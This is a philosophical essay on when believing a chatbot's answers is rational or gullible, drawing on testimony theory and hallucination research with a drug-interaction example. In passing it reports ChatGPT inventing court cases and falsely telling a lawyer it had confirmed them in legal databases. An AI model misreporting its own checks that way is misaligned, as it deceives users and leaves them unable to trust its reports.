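# When trusting an AI's word is rational and when it is gullible

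## What it means to take a chatbot's word

In philosophy, testimony is a statement that someone offers as true and that a hearer may believe on the speaker's word. It includes a friend's report of last night's score as well as evidence in court. People now believe many things because a chatbot such as ChatGPT told them so, and philosophers have begun to ask whether the standards for believing a person also apply to chatbots. Here, "AI testimony" means a statement that a chatbot gives a user as true, whether or not chatbots can really testify, which philosophers dispute.

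A user with a sore back asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with another common medicine, reads that she can, and takes both. The answer is right if the other medicine is paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), but wrong if it is the low-dose aspirin she takes every day for her heart. *Cautions with other medicines*, a page from the NHS, Britain's public health service, lists paracetamol as safe to take with ibuprofen but advises against combining ibuprofen with aspirin without talking to a pharmacist or doctor. Patient.info's *Can I take Aspirin and Boots ibuprofen together?* gives one reason: ibuprofen can block aspirin from attaching to platelets, the blood cells involved in clotting, so that the aspirin no longer thins the blood effectively. The user would probably not notice the problem, because her back would hurt less and the advice would therefore seem good.

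Many people are in her position. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI tools for health information or advice in the past year. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor or other provider. These figures don't measure how many believed what they read, because people can see a doctor even if they believe the chatbot, or disregard its advice without seeing one.

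### How the answer comes about

A chatbot runs on a language model, a network of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers build one. In the first stage, pretraining, they show the network an enormous body of text and adjust the connections so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model computes the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. To produce a reply, the software selects a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* adds that the process is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

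Pretraining alone produces a program that continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on example conversations, and after that on responses that people have ranked, so that it comes to favour the kind of reply the raters preferred. Some chatbots can also search the web and compose a reply from the user's question and the text of the retrieved pages. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a test of the three chatbots on drug questions from Thailand, Copilot's answers cited websites including the NHS, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini gave no citations. A citation gives the user a page to check, but it does not guarantee that the answer is accurate, because the model may have misreported the page.

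Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system built this way only predicts words and so could be right only by accident. The training objective does not fully describe what the system can do, and later training optimises it for more than prediction. The medicine case is a small example. Correct statements about ibuprofen and paracetamol are common in published text, and a model that has absorbed the pattern will tend to reproduce them. Given how the system works, however, a reader cannot assume that a fluent answer has passed a separate check for truth.

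### Why a false answer reads like a true one

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to both stages of a model's development. OpenAI's summary of the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), explains the first stage, pretraining, by contrasting spelling with pets' birthdays. A large model almost never misspells because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen the date often enough cannot work it out from other facts. Statements in pretraining text are not labeled true or false, and a model learns from them how a statement of a birthday normally sounds whether or not it has learned the date. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's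 doctoral dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong.

The second part of the argument is that scoring can reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better however small *p* is, even at the 1 in 365 chance of getting a stranger's birthday right. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, a guess scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, guessing is better only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, Vempala (2025) proposes penalizing wrong answers in this way. Developers have mostly used scoring without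 a penalty, and they tune their models to do well on it.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older model ranks higher if only right answers count. Neither model is current, so the comparison shows the trade-off but not how often today's chatbots err.

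Human ratings can also encourage hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters prefer responses that agree with them, so a rater who believes that ibuprofen and aspirin are safe to take together may reward a reply that says so. The same paper cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, whereas OpenAI holds that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof treats any output that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, and a refusal could count as one without telling the user anything false.

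If the argument about guessing is right, wrong answers should often come without a sign of doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five openly available models, each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. Raters found no hedge such as "I think" or "might" in 75.3% of the wrong answers. Hedges were more common in wrong answers than in right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), so they gave some indication of which answers were wrong, but not much. The study covered no proprietary models, and the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged caveats. Even so, the user with the sore back should expect that "Yes, you can take these together" will often look the same whichever medicine she asked about.

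### Testimony, justification and knowledge

None of this makes it foolish to depend on a source one cannot fully check, because people do so all the time. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, points out that most people rely on the word of others even to know that the earth is round, and have no other way of knowing their birthday or who their biological parents are. David Hume thought that trust in testimony needs support from experience, but he still held that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from what others report, and that it is "even necessary to human life". Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes the line to show how much the opposing camps share, since they seldom dispute that people learn from others and mostly debate how and when they do. The user who rings a pharmacist or reads the leaflet in the box instead of asking a chatbot is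 still taking someone's word.

A belief is justified, or rational, when the believer has good enough grounds for it or formed it in a good enough way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares two informants. If a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won, you are clearly justified in believing her. The harder case is a stranger who tells you the same thing, when you know nothing about the stranger's honesty and have no particular reason for doubt. Reductionists hold that you need positive evidence of the stranger's reliability, while anti-reductionists hold that you may believe the stranger by default.

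Both camps agree that some information, called a defeater, can remove or weaken the justification for a belief. A defeater may count directly against the answer, as a warning in the aspirin leaflet would, or against the source, as when the user asks the same question again and gets the opposite reply. Further information can also undermine a defeater, for instance if the leaflet turns out to belong to a different medicine. General warnings are harder to classify. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* cautions that outputs may be inaccurate or untruthful, which gives a user who has read it some reason to be careful with every answer but no information about which ones are bad.

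To count as knowledge, a justified belief must also be true, and not just by luck. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* recounts a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* in which travellers depend on a guide, and the question is whether he must know the road or whether a true belief about it is enough. A true belief is enough to get them there. But a traveller choosing between guides has a different problem, since a guide who happens to be right about this road gives no assurance about the next one. Similarly, a chatbot's lucky guess about two medicines is useful but gives no assurance about its next answer.

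Reliability is the share of a source's statements, of a given kind, that are true. A source can be reliable on one kind of question and not on another. In the Thai drug-information test, ChatGPT answered every question about adverse effects correctly, yet all three chatbots did poorly on dietary and herbal supplements. Four questions per category are too few to establish a rate, but the results show why a single figure for chatbot accuracy would be of little help to someone with a particular question. Trust is calibrated when its strength matches the source's reliability on the question at hand. If a chatbot were right about common painkillers 95 times in 100, a calibrated user with no other information would be about 95% confident in its answer, but she would not carry that confidence over to herbal remedies. She would still have to decide whether 95% is enough to act on when the medicine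 protects her heart and she could easily phone a pharmacist.

### Trust and reliance

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from mere reliance, a distinction that owes most to Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. Baier describes trust as reliance on another's good will, whereas mere reliance can rest on a person's habits or fears. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose routine was so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, because he had made no commitment to them. Someone who trusts, Baier wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* observes that most later writers have dropped the idea of being let down and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. The idea is worth keeping here because it describes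 cases such as a pharmacist who answers a customer's question carelessly, which lets her down without betraying her.

Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, apply the distinction to machines. It makes no sense for a driver to resent a speedometer that fails, whereas a health professional who misses a common disease deserves reproach. They conclude that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. This seems right about the speedometer. A chatbot is less simple because a company trains it, offers it to the public and profits from its use. Baier's example of a shopkeeper fits the company better than the example of Kant. Customers may rely on the shopkeeper not to sell poisoned food because he cares about his profits, and they may also trust him not to want them harmed. A user can both rely on and trust the company behind a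 chatbot in the same way, whatever she thinks of the chatbot.

In ordinary usage, "trust" has a looser meaning, often only relying on something without checking it. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted AI tools at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. The question was about reliability, so a respondent could say yes without believing that the tool had any good will toward her.

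### Three questions about one answer

When a chatbot's answer leads to harm, we can ask whether the user's belief was rational, whether she deserves blame if it was not, and who is accountable for the harm. Commentators tend to mix these questions together, asking at once whether the user was a fool and whether the company is at fault.

Believing a chatbot can be rational even when its answer is false, and gullible even when its answer is true. Suppose a careful user has asked the same chatbot about a dozen common medicines, compared each reply with the printed leaflet and found no errors. She then asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her daily aspirin, and believes the reply, which is wrong. She has good evidence that the chatbot is reliable on such questions and no sign of a problem with this reply, so on most accounts her belief is rational, though false. A second user asks an unfamiliar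 app whether she can take ibuprofen with paracetamol. That morning the app gave her two contradictory answers about another medicine, but she did not treat this as a warning. The app says "yes", and she believes it. The answer is true, but she would also have believed a "yes" about aspirin. Gullibility is a disposition to believe what one is told without due sensitivity to signs that it may be false, so she is gullible even though this answer was correct.

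People can fall short of a standard without being at fault, so blame needs a separate argument. Epistemic blame is criticizing someone for a fault in how they formed or kept a belief. Suppose the second user was feverish, in pain and awake at three in the morning with no one to ask. Her belief would be no better supported, but few people would hold it against her. Lack of access to care may excuse people in the same way. Among KFF's AI health users, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

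Responsibility for harm depends not only on how the user reasoned but also on what the developer, the company that trained the model, knew about its errors, and what the deployer, the company that offers it to users, did to prevent them. The gullible user who takes paracetamol forms her belief badly but suffers no harm, so no one is responsible for any. The careful user who takes aspirin may be harmed even though she made no mistake in reasoning. Now suppose the gullible user takes aspirin instead, and the developer has known for months that its model gets this pair wrong. Her credulity doesn't show that the developer acted well, and the developer's neglect doesn't make her belief more rational.

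## The view that trust needs positive evidence

Reductionists ask for positive evidence that a speaker is reliable because they deny that a speaker's word justifies belief on its own. They hold that when a hearer is justified in believing what someone tells her, the justification ultimately comes from the sources she uses for everything else, such as perception, memory and inference from experience. Álvarez and Espinosa therefore define reductionism as requiring evidence of reliability that does not itself come from testimony.

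### Hume on witnesses and miracles

Philosophers usually trace reductionism to the essay on miracles in David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume argues that we should believe witnesses because experience has taught us that they are mostly right. In a philosophy master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) quotes Hume's phrase for this, the "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". On this account, a report is evidence in the way that smoke is evidence of fire, and it deserves as much confidence as our experience of similar reports supports. Dan O'Brien, whom DuVall mentions, instead draws on Hume's *Treatise* to argue that Hume was an anti-reductionist.

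Miracles are the extreme case. Suppose several people say they saw a dead man come back to life. Our experience of honest witnesses supports the report, but all our experience of death counts against it. Hume concludes that we should believe such a report only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. The same reasoning applies to ordinary claims. Suppose a chatbot that has always been right about painkillers tells the user with the sore back that the warning in her aspirin leaflet is out of date. She has to weigh the chatbot's record against the leaflet and judge which source is more likely to be wrong.

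### Global and local reductionism

A global reductionist holds that a hearer needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable, and that none of this evidence may rest on testimony. But nobody has checked more than a small share of reports in person, and most of the facts one might check them against also came from other people. In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) agrees with anti-reductionists that nobody could meet the global reductionist's demand, because children acquire their language and their basic picture of the world by simply believing what adults tell them.

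Fricker instead defends local reductionism, which requires grounds for trusting this speaker about this statement. Those grounds may include things the hearer has learned from other people, as long as they don't assume that this speaker is right. She argues that even a general finding about testimony would not settle whether to trust a particular statement. Someone who is notoriously inaccurate can still be right about what she had for breakfast, and a normally reliable person may be a poor guide to something she is emotionally involved in.

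The careful user compared a dozen of the chatbot's replies with printed leaflets. Read strictly, Álvarez and Espinosa's definition rules out the leaflets as evidence, because they are testimony too. On Fricker's view they count, because they do not depend on the chatbot's word.

Fricker opposes the view that hearers have a general right to presume that speakers are trustworthy. Its defenders argue that hearers must have this right, because people gain knowledge from testimony but usually cannot confirm for themselves that a speaker is trustworthy. She thinks hearers often can confirm this about a particular speaker, and that a general right to presume it would be "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She returned to the dispute in *Telling and Trusting* (1995).

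### Sincerity, competence and monitoring

For Fricker, a speaker is trustworthy about a statement if she is both sincere, meaning that she believes it, and competent, meaning that if she were sincerely to assert it, it would be true. If she is both, the statement is true. The definition says "would be true" because competence has to be a fact about the speaker as well as about the subject. If making a true statement were enough to be trustworthy, anyone who already knew that ibuprofen and paracetamol are safe together could conclude that a stranger who said so was trustworthy, even if the stranger had chosen the answer by tossing a coin. Similarly, checking one chatbot answer shows whether that answer is true, but very little about whether anyone could have expected the chatbot to get it right.

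Fricker requires the hearer to monitor the speaker every time, which means staying alert during the exchange so that she would notice and respond to any signs of insincerity or incompetence. This does not require investigating everyone who tells her the time. Most monitoring happens without conscious thought, and afterwards the hearer may be able to say only that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal". While she monitors, she may assume sincerity until something suggests otherwise. She may also assume competence on matters about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names or where they work. On most other matters she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities, and more of it when a mistake would be costly. A stranger at a bus stop who says that ibuprofen and aspirin mix well may be sincere, but the hearer should find out whether he is a pharmacist before she believes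 him.

These allowances rest on facts about people. We may presume that strangers know their own names because they nearly always do, and Fricker holds that the presumption would no longer hold in a community where they didn't. A user therefore can't extend it to chatbots until she has learned which topics, if any, they are nearly always right about.

*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) draws on psychological research into how well people detect deception to argue that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. If so, a hearer who attends to a speaker's face and voice gains less protection than Fricker supposed. But the research concerns lying, so it is no argument against finding out whether the man at the bus stop is a pharmacist. A chatbot has no face or manner to study, so monitoring one would mostly have to rely on this kind of background knowledge.

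### Monitoring a chatbot

DuVall applies Fricker's test to chatbots and concludes that a user could not find one credible even if it were sincere and competent. A chatbot has no body language or tone of voice, and no apparent reason to lie or to tell the truth, so the user cannot explain why it said something as she could with a friend. DuVall also argues that because chatbots always reply, a reply is no sign that the chatbot had good grounds for it, whereas a person who sometimes admits ignorance is more credible when she does make a claim.

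This last point does not hold for every model, since one of OpenAI's 2025 models declined to answer about half the questions on SimpleQA. The point about voice and body language would also count against the leaflet in a medicine box, yet few reductionists would deny that patients can learn from it, because readers know roughly who wrote it and what a manufacturer risks by getting it wrong. The real difficulty is that most users know much less about where a chatbot's answer comes from and what its maker risks if it is wrong.

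Fricker thinks that understanding why a speaker makes a statement is better evidence than a record of past successes. She alludes to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected food from the person who had fed it every day, but who wrung its neck instead. The chicken would have had better grounds for its prediction if it had understood the person's intentions. Users can partly understand chatbots in this way. Models learn consistent patterns well but tend to guess at arbitrary details they have rarely encountered. OpenAI gives spelling as an example of the first and pets' birthdays as an example of the second. Someone who knows this has a reason to trust an answer about two common painkillers more than one about the title of a stranger's dissertation. This understanding is rough and won't reveal which answers about painkillers are wrong, but it is the sort of positive evidence that a local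 reductionist asks for.

Sincerity may be the wrong thing to look for in a machine. DuVall notes that by 2025 Elizabeth Fricker herself was arguing that AI systems cannot testify at all. Fricker's 1994 paper had already distinguished a "barometer" approach, in which someone learns from the sounds creatures make by finding out what those sounds correlate with, without treating them as speech. A user who treats a chatbot this way need not ask whether it is sincere, but she still needs evidence that its answers match the facts.

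### Five ways of judging a claim online

*On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) considers what evidence could support trust when a user has just read a chatbot's claim and has not confirmed it elsewhere. Magnus has no general objection to believing machines. For example, he believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. To see whether a chatbot deserves even that much trust, he considers five methods that people commonly use to judge claims on the internet, which he had earlier discussed in connection with Wikipedia. His main example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, which answered without searching the web. Many chatbots now search and link to pages, which weakens some of his objections more than others.

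One method is to ask whether the source is an authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of how people write but no independent model of the world they write about. He therefore calls its output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. He compares it to a chess program trained on everything people have written about chess, which might play decently and then make an illegal move or tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on records of the board game Othello and found evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that this model was trained only on Othello games, while a chatbot's training text mixes such games with the history of Othello and essays on Shakespeare's play.

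His reply gives a reason to expect a chatbot's picture of the board to be less dependable, but not to think that it has none. Authority also doesn't obviously require a concern for truth. A railway timetable has no such concern, but passengers treat it as authoritative because of the people who compile it. Search makes a more practical difference, because it can give users links to check. Magnus recounts how a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. A lawyer who gets a link can open it and see whether the decision exists, relying on the authority of the court's records instead of the chatbot's. If she doesn't open it, she is still relying on the chatbot's.

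People also commonly use style to judge whether to trust a writer. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually pick up the facts of a field while learning to talk like its members. Magnus points out that this connection doesn't hold for language models, since training gives them the style of experts whether or not the content is right. Web search doesn't weaken this objection, because a model can summarise a page it has misread in the same polished prose as one it has read correctly.

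A reader can also consider whether the claim is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. In one reply, it wrote that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. This is clearly wrong because the name includes Rudner and Douglas, and a reader might reasonably discount the rest of the reply. Magnus concludes that checking plausibility only helps to discard absurd answers. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, the hearer can assume that she is not just speculating. But he argues that a chatbot makes no distinction between assertion and conjecture, so its plausible answer may be a guess.

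This is a little too strong for newer models. Some decline to answer when they would otherwise guess, and Sadi and colleagues found hedges somewhat more often in wrong answers than in right ones. A reader who follows a link can also check whether the original author was reporting a finding or speculating. But the objection to treating plausibility as a positive sign largely holds, because "Yes, you can take these together" sounds just as plausible about aspirin as about paracetamol.

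A fourth method, which Magnus calls "calibration," is to test a source on what one already knows and trust it on the rest if it passes. (Calibrated trust, as defined earlier, is a different idea.) This works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the hearer's did. It can fail with ChatGPT. ChatGPT could give good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, but when Magnus asked directly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it replied that it had no information. When Magnus instead asked about inductive risk first and then about its relation to the thesis, ChatGPT produced several paragraphs that were often badly wrong. A reader who knew about inductive risk would have seen it pass the test and then believed the errors, which the test question had helped cause.

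A chatbot may also stop being reliable near the limit of the reader's own knowledge, because what readers know is often what many people have written about, and models tend to do best on the same topics. Search partly weakens this objection, since a system that finds one of the few papers on the thesis does not have to guess what the thesis is. But the next search may turn up a poor page or none, so a few right answers give limited assurance. How much assurance a longer record gives is a statistical question.

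The last method is sampling, or consulting several sources and believing what more than one of them supports. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, adds little. The lawyer's second question to ChatGPT only produced a second falsehood. Magnus also asks why a user who is going to consult traditional sources anyway would consult the chatbot at all. One good reason is that a chatbot that searches can find those sources. Links help most with this method, although the chatbot has chosen the pages and some may have copied from others. They make checking easier, but Magnus expects that people who want a quick answer will often look no further, and someone who never opens the links is no better placed than a user in 2023.

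Magnus offers his survey as a caution and says it does not prove that chatbots cannot be trusted. He allows that people can combine these five methods and that there may be others. He advises trusting chatbots only for a reason one can explain clearly, which is close to what a local reductionist would ask. A published accuracy test might supply such a reason, but he warns that results for one chatbot do not carry over to another and that developers keep changing the systems.

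### Children and the shortage of evidence

A small child knows her grandmother's name because her parents told her. She has no evidence that her parents are reliable, and she may not yet understand that people can say false things. If knowledge from testimony requires evidence that the speaker is reliable, she seems not to know the name, which is hard to accept.

Fricker calls the child's attitude simple trust and agrees that everyone starts with it. She replies that, according to developmental psychologists, children learn to lie very early, so they may also grasp early that a speaker's statement can be false. She adds that anyone who still finds her theory too demanding may be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification at all. Neither reply helps with the youngest children, who lack this kind of knowledge on her view. A reductionist could instead hold adults to a stricter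 standard because they are able to meet it, which seems more plausible than denying that toddlers know their relatives' names. This would also keep the demand for evidence for most chatbot users.

The other main objection is that no one could gather enough evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes our dependence on testimony as far-reaching, and a person who tried to verify every report her beliefs rest on would never finish. This is a serious problem for global reductionism. Fricker replies that a hearer can assess the speaker in front of her using what she already believes, including much that she learned from others, without having to justify all those beliefs at once.

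An anti-reductionist may answer that this only hides the unsupported trust. The user checks the chatbot against a leaflet, and trusts the leaflet because she has heard that regulators review it. If she keeps going back, she will come to someone she believed without evidence. Fricker admits that our beliefs have this history but denies that it undermines them, because we can criticise our ways of forming beliefs only by relying on beliefs we already have. A set of beliefs can fit together well and still be false, so whether this reply is enough depends on how much support beliefs can give one another. Fricker's reply works best when the user's other sources are independent of the chatbot. If the same chatbot wrote those sources, their agreement with it would be little evidence that it is right.

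Fricker does not claim that a hearer can always find the evidence. Someone who opens an unfamiliar medical chatbot may have no evidence for or against trusting it. A local reductionist would tell her to learn something about it before believing its answer, whereas an anti-reductionist would ask whether she has any reason to doubt it.

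## The view that trust is the starting point

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anti-reductionists let a hearer believe by default because they regard testimony as its own source of warrant, meaning whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) gives the example of a stranger who tells you that she grew up in Spokane. Most people would believe her, and anti-reductionists think they would be right to. Anti-reductionists disagree among themselves about why, and the reason affects whether the same default could apply to a machine.

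### Reid on honesty and belief

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, argued in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people have complementary natural tendencies to speak the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and to believe what others say, which he called the principle of credulity. He thought that lying takes effort and a motive, so even great liars tell far more truths than lies.

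Reid's evidence for credulity came from children. In a passage that Graham quotes, Reid reasons that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience. Instead, it is strongest in childhood, and experience later restrains it. He adds that children who waited for evidence before believing anyone could never learn anything.

Fricker accepts that children believe what they are told before they have evidence. But this doesn't show that their beliefs are justified, since credulous children in a community of habitual liars would mostly learn falsehoods. Reid therefore also needs his principle of veracity, which says that human beings happen to be disposed to tell the truth.

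### Coady on a shared language

C. A. J. Coady argues in *Testimony* (1992) that any shared language presupposes that many reports are true. Hume says experience taught us that reports usually match the facts, which implies that experience could have taught us the opposite. Coady asks us to imagine a community of Martians whose reports match the facts no better than chance. A visitor would hear their word for "tree" as often in empty fields as in forests, and could never work out what it meant. Martian children could not learn it either. Coady concludes that such a community could not have a language for making reports.

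The argument works best for simple reports about things in plain view, because people learn words from such reports. It shows much less about specialised subjects, where a community can share a language and still be wrong. For centuries physicians recommended bloodletting for fevers, and their patients understood the advice even though it was wrong.

### Burge's Acceptance Principle

Tyler Burge's "Content Preservation" (1993) states this default as the Acceptance Principle, under which people are entitled to accept what someone presents as true if they find it intelligible, unless they have stronger reasons not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that an entitlement, unlike a justification that consists of reasons, is a right to rely on something, and a person can have that right without understanding it or being able to defend it. Children, for example,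 are entitled to believe their eyes even though they cannot explain why vision is reliable.

Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of truth, though other evidence can outweigh it. Producing such a statement normally takes beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons, so the statement is a sign of a rational source. A rational source is in turn a sign of truth, because rational beings form mostly true beliefs in normal conditions and do not make assertions about matters they are not competent to judge. The argument is not specific to human beings, so it would apply equally to what Graham calls "an intelligent blob".

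One objection is that rational people sometimes lie. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests, so a liar goes against reason in one respect even when the lie benefits her. A hearer may presume sincerity unless there are signs that the speaker has a special interest in deceiving.

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason alone. A thing can have a function without usually fulfilling it. A rabbit's danger detection may give more false alarms than true ones and still keep enough rabbits alive. Much testimony also reports what people have seen, and Burge himself came to hold that perception is not reliable by its nature. Finally, reason may have the function of giving the truth to the person who reasons, but not of passing it on to others. Assertion is an action, and someone who lies for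 a good practical reason can be just as rational as someone who takes a nap instead of a walk.

Graham defends the principle on empirical grounds instead. If default trust followed from reason alone, it might cover anything that produces intelligible statements, including chatbots. But if it depends on facts about how people deal with one another, we would have to find out whether similar facts hold for chatbots.

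### Defeaters and the charge of gullibility

Fricker objected that a general right to trust would permit gullibility. Burge, however, calls this right a starting point for reasoning, and wonders whether it could ever settle what to believe "for anyone over the age of eleven". By that age most people have learned that advertisements are often exaggerated and that friends misremember, and such knowledge can override the right to trust.

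When the man at the bus stop says that ibuprofen and aspirin mix well, Fricker would have the hearer find out whether he is a pharmacist. An anti-reductionist can give the same advice, because most adults know that few strangers understand drug interactions, and this gives them a reason to doubt him. If the hearer doesn't know this, as a child might not, the anti-reductionist says that she may believe him and Fricker says that she may not.

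So this view permits a hearer to believe more when she knows less. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) raises the related objection that Burge's view cannot adequately separate legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. An anti-reductionist can reply that defeaters distinguish the two, but they do so only for hearers who know something about who the experts are.

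Some anti-reductionists therefore add a requirement to stay alert for defeaters, which DuVall credits to Goldberg and Henderson (2006). The user who believed her app in the afternoon, after it had contradicted itself that morning, fails this requirement. She ignored a defeater, so her trust is not justified by default. With this requirement, the view no longer allows gullibility, if gullibility means insensitivity to signs of falsehood.

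Requiring hearers to stay alert helps only when there are warning signs to notice. Michaelian gives reason to doubt that people are good at spotting liars, and Sadi and colleagues found that chatbots often give wrong answers without hedging. If mistakes look like correct answers, an alert hearer will still believe many of them, so whether trusting by default is a good policy depends mainly on how common mistakes are.

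### Do the arguments apply to chatbots?

Of Reid's two principles, only credulity clearly applies to chatbots. People may believe a chatbot as they would a person because it writes as people do, but it has no natural disposition to speak the truth. Training a model for accuracy could substitute for that disposition, but a user would need evidence that the training had succeeded, and Reid's view was meant to let her trust without first finding evidence.

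Coady's argument gives some indirect support for trusting chatbots. If a shared language requires many true reports, the human writing that models learn from must contain many truths about ordinary things. But his argument is about a whole community and does not show that each member is reliable. English would still work as a shared language if one chatbot were wrong about everything, because people would know what the words meant from talking to each other.

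*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) questions how much of the original support survives training. It argues that a language model inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of a testifier. This inheritance supports belief, on its account, only if corrections also survive training. It predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than they preserve sources and defeaters. For instance, a model might learn the usual form of advice about painkillers but lose the exception for people who take aspirin daily.

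Burge's argument looks the most promising, because chatbots produce intelligible sentences and his reasoning does not require a human speaker. The argument relies on two default entitlements, which *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) separates. A hearer may rely on her own understanding of the words and on the rationality of their source. Hattiangadi and Schoubye challenge the first in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They hold that literal meaning requires intentions that models lack, which would leave the user with nothing to understand. Burge has a partial answer, because he accepts a broader version of his principle that covers what a hearer seems to understand, even if she is mistaken about what the speaker said. A user might therefore start out entitled to believe what she takes a meaningless output to mean.

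The entitlement to rely on the source's rationality is harder to extend to chatbots. Burge says a rational person would not make assertions about matters outside her competence. Yet if Kalai and colleagues are right, common scoring methods reward models for making such assertions. So even if a chatbot counts as rational in some sense, an intelligible answer from it is weaker evidence of competence than one from a careful person.

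Burge's account of normal conditions raises a further problem. Graham reads these as the conditions in which our ability to understand language evolved and in which we learned to speak. Until recently, people in those conditions talked almost only with other humans. An entitlement can persist outside them as long as the hearer has no reason to think anything has changed. A customer who mistakes a shop's automated assistant for an employee may therefore be entitled to believe it. Someone who opens ChatGPT knows she is not talking to a person, so she has a reason to ask whether the usual presumption still holds.

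### What Burge said about computers

Burge discussed machines in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), using mathematical proof as his example. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked more cases than anyone could check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, because it depends on experience of how computers behave. According to the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, Burge replied that using a computer need not add an empirical element, so people can know the theorem a priori, meaning without support from sensory experience.

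Burge's view of memory helps explain how this could be true. A mathematician working through a long proof by hand relies on memory to keep the earlier steps in place. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge holds that memory used in this way preserves each step along with its warrant. The mathematician does not need to add "my memory is reliable" as a premise. By analogy, she might rely on a computer's result without adding a premise about its hardware.

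Burge later revised his view, deciding that beliefs based on other people's words always have some empirical support, because the hearer has to perceive the words. The same reasoning seems to apply to a theorem read from a screen. But he still held that our most basic warrant for believing others does not depend on an inference about their reliability, which is the part of his view that would matter to a chatbot user.

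However, the analogy between proof software and chatbots is limited. Programmers write proof software to follow mathematical rules at every step, so the result is correct if the program and the hardware work as intended. A chatbot can work exactly as its developers intended and still produce a false sentence. A user therefore has little reason to doubt the result of proof software without evidence of a fault, but she can have reason to doubt a chatbot's answer even when nothing has malfunctioned.

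### Treating answers as testimony

People may already have extended the default to chatbots in practice. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) points out that users challenge a chatbot's claims, accept its corrections, cite its answers and become frustrated when it is evasive. He concludes that in ordinary conversation people treat chatbots as informants whose claims they can question, rather than as instruments they read, such as thermometers. He bases this on introspection, product design and everyday behaviour, and does not present it as formal social science.

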